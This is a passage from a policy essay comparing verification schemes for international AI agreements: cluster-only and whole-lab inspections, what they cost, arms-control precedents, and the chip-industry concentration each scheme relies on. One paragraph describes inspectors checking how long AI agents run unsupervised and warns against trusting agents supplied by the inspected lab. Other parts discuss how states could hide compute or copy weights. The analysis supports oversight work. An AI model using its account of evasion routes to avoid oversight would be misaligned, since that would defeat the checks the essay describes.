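In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much narrower programme. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. They would not need to read a developer's code, which should make companies less worried about their trade secrets.

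This works if frontier training remains so expensive that only five to ten companies can do it. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. A basic chip registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures most advanced chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if distributed training or more efficient methods let developers avoid giant clusters.

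A government could afford to inspect either a few sites or many, so cost is a weak reason to choose one over the other. At the prices given earlier, sending four people to a site for three days costs $26,800. Visiting the 50 largest data centres once a year would cost $1.3 million, and visiting 500 would cost $13.4 million and occupy about 36 full-time inspectors.

How widely to inspect depends on who might cheat. A well-known company under domestic law has little reason to scatter its chips, and Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centres may be enough in that case. But if inspectors visited only the biggest clusters, a state that secretly meant to break its promise to stop large training runs would know which sites to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to inspect all of the largest clusters and a random selection of smaller ones.

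### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja designed whole-lab inspection for detailed rules about research, because counting chips can't show whether a company is following them. It would place American inspectors in Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. The inspectors would see as much as a company's head of information security does, but they would have no power to change anything.

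If an agreement banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors would sort a company's computing jobs by size and ask what the largest were for. They would check how long AI agents worked without supervision and make sure that only people could start a training run. If the agreement limited post-training, which teaches a model particular skills after its initial training, they would read the training data to see which skills it targeted. They might allow work on medicine or safety and stop work on other skills. AI agents would help them search the records, though inspectors would be unwise to rely on agents supplied by that company.

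One objection is that each country would be giving its rival its most valuable research. Choussat and Khoja answer that these secrets are already poorly protected, because employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break in. They expect a country that raced ahead to lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

This answer is only partly convincing, because a spy gets fragments, while an inspector with full access could read everything in order and ask the engineers to explain it. If the agreement collapsed after a year, both countries would keep what they had learned. Similar worries have blocked inspections before. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. He also thinks concern about espionage is one reason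 an international AI agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China.

Choussat and Khoja expect both governments to consent because dangerous AI could harm either country wherever it was built. If one refused, the other could restrict its chip supplies, sabotage its suppliers or interfere with its training runs. These threats might get a government to negotiate, but they could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

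The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. In September they decided to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) adds that the next exchange in a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits was due by November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, examines what the two countries could verify and the limits of cooperation.

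To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing at declared projects, then search satellite images and electricity data for any computing unaccounted for. One commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that a classified site would never be open to inspectors. A reply argued that refusing access would justify sabotage, as with nuclear enrichment plants. Sabotage would punish a refusal but wouldn't reveal what is happening inside the site.

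Choussat and Khoja call the scheme low-cost but don't estimate how many inspectors it needs. The earlier table of headquarters lists seven American companies and eight Chinese ones. Twenty inspectors at each, the size of the larger teams that supervise big American banks, would total 300 people and cost about $92 million a year. Recruiting that many could be harder than paying them. METR has 27 technical staff, and the American inspectors would have to read Chinese messages and code comments.

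Clustering would help China's inspectors more than America's. A Chinese team based in the Bay Area could cover five of the seven American companies, while American inspectors would need bases in Beijing, around Shanghai and Hangzhou, and in Shenzhen.

### How treaty inspectors have handled distance

Arms-control inspectors go where the weapons are. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors travelled to bases thousands of kilometres apart to check specific details, such as the number of warheads on a missile. Both countries accepted the travel as a minor inconvenience because it helped them learn what weapons the other had.

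Some earlier treaties based inspectors at a single site. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans lived in Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, and the Soviets near Salt Lake City. A team of 30 at an AI data centre would cost about $9 million a year, a small sum compared with the cost of building one of the largest sites.

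The IAEA covers many more places. It has recently made roughly 3,000 visits a year to about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, with a safeguards budget of around €150 million. That is about €50,000 per visit, including laboratories, cameras and headquarters staff. Most of its inspectors work from Vienna, but it also has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo because Canada and Japan have so many facilities. An AI inspectorate that copied this would put its field offices near data centres, perhaps in Ohio or Texas.

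These regimes took a long time to build and could fail when a government withdrew its cooperation. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

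AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. Ansari notes that chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with a radiation scanner, and that a thief can copy model weights without removing anything. Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether someone had copied a model to another location.

### Which kinds of concentration the designs need

The designs depend on different facts about the AI industry.

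| Design | Few developers | Offices close together | Compute at few sites | Few chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections (Wasil and colleagues) | Helps a little | Not needed | Very helpful | Helps check declarations |
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Helps with interviews | Slightly helps with interviews | Reduces the number of devices | Helps add security features |
| Chip tracking (Scher and Thiergart) | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Essential |
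| Largest clusters only (Belfield) | Essential | Not needed | Essential | Very helpful |
| Whole-lab inspection (Choussat and Khoja) | Essential | Saves some travel | Helpful | Essential for finding hidden projects |

Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip making could weaken enough to undermine these designs by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. New security features for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so they might arrive too late.

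New chip production is most likely to happen in China, in which case American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could also take chips from the production line to check for the required security features.
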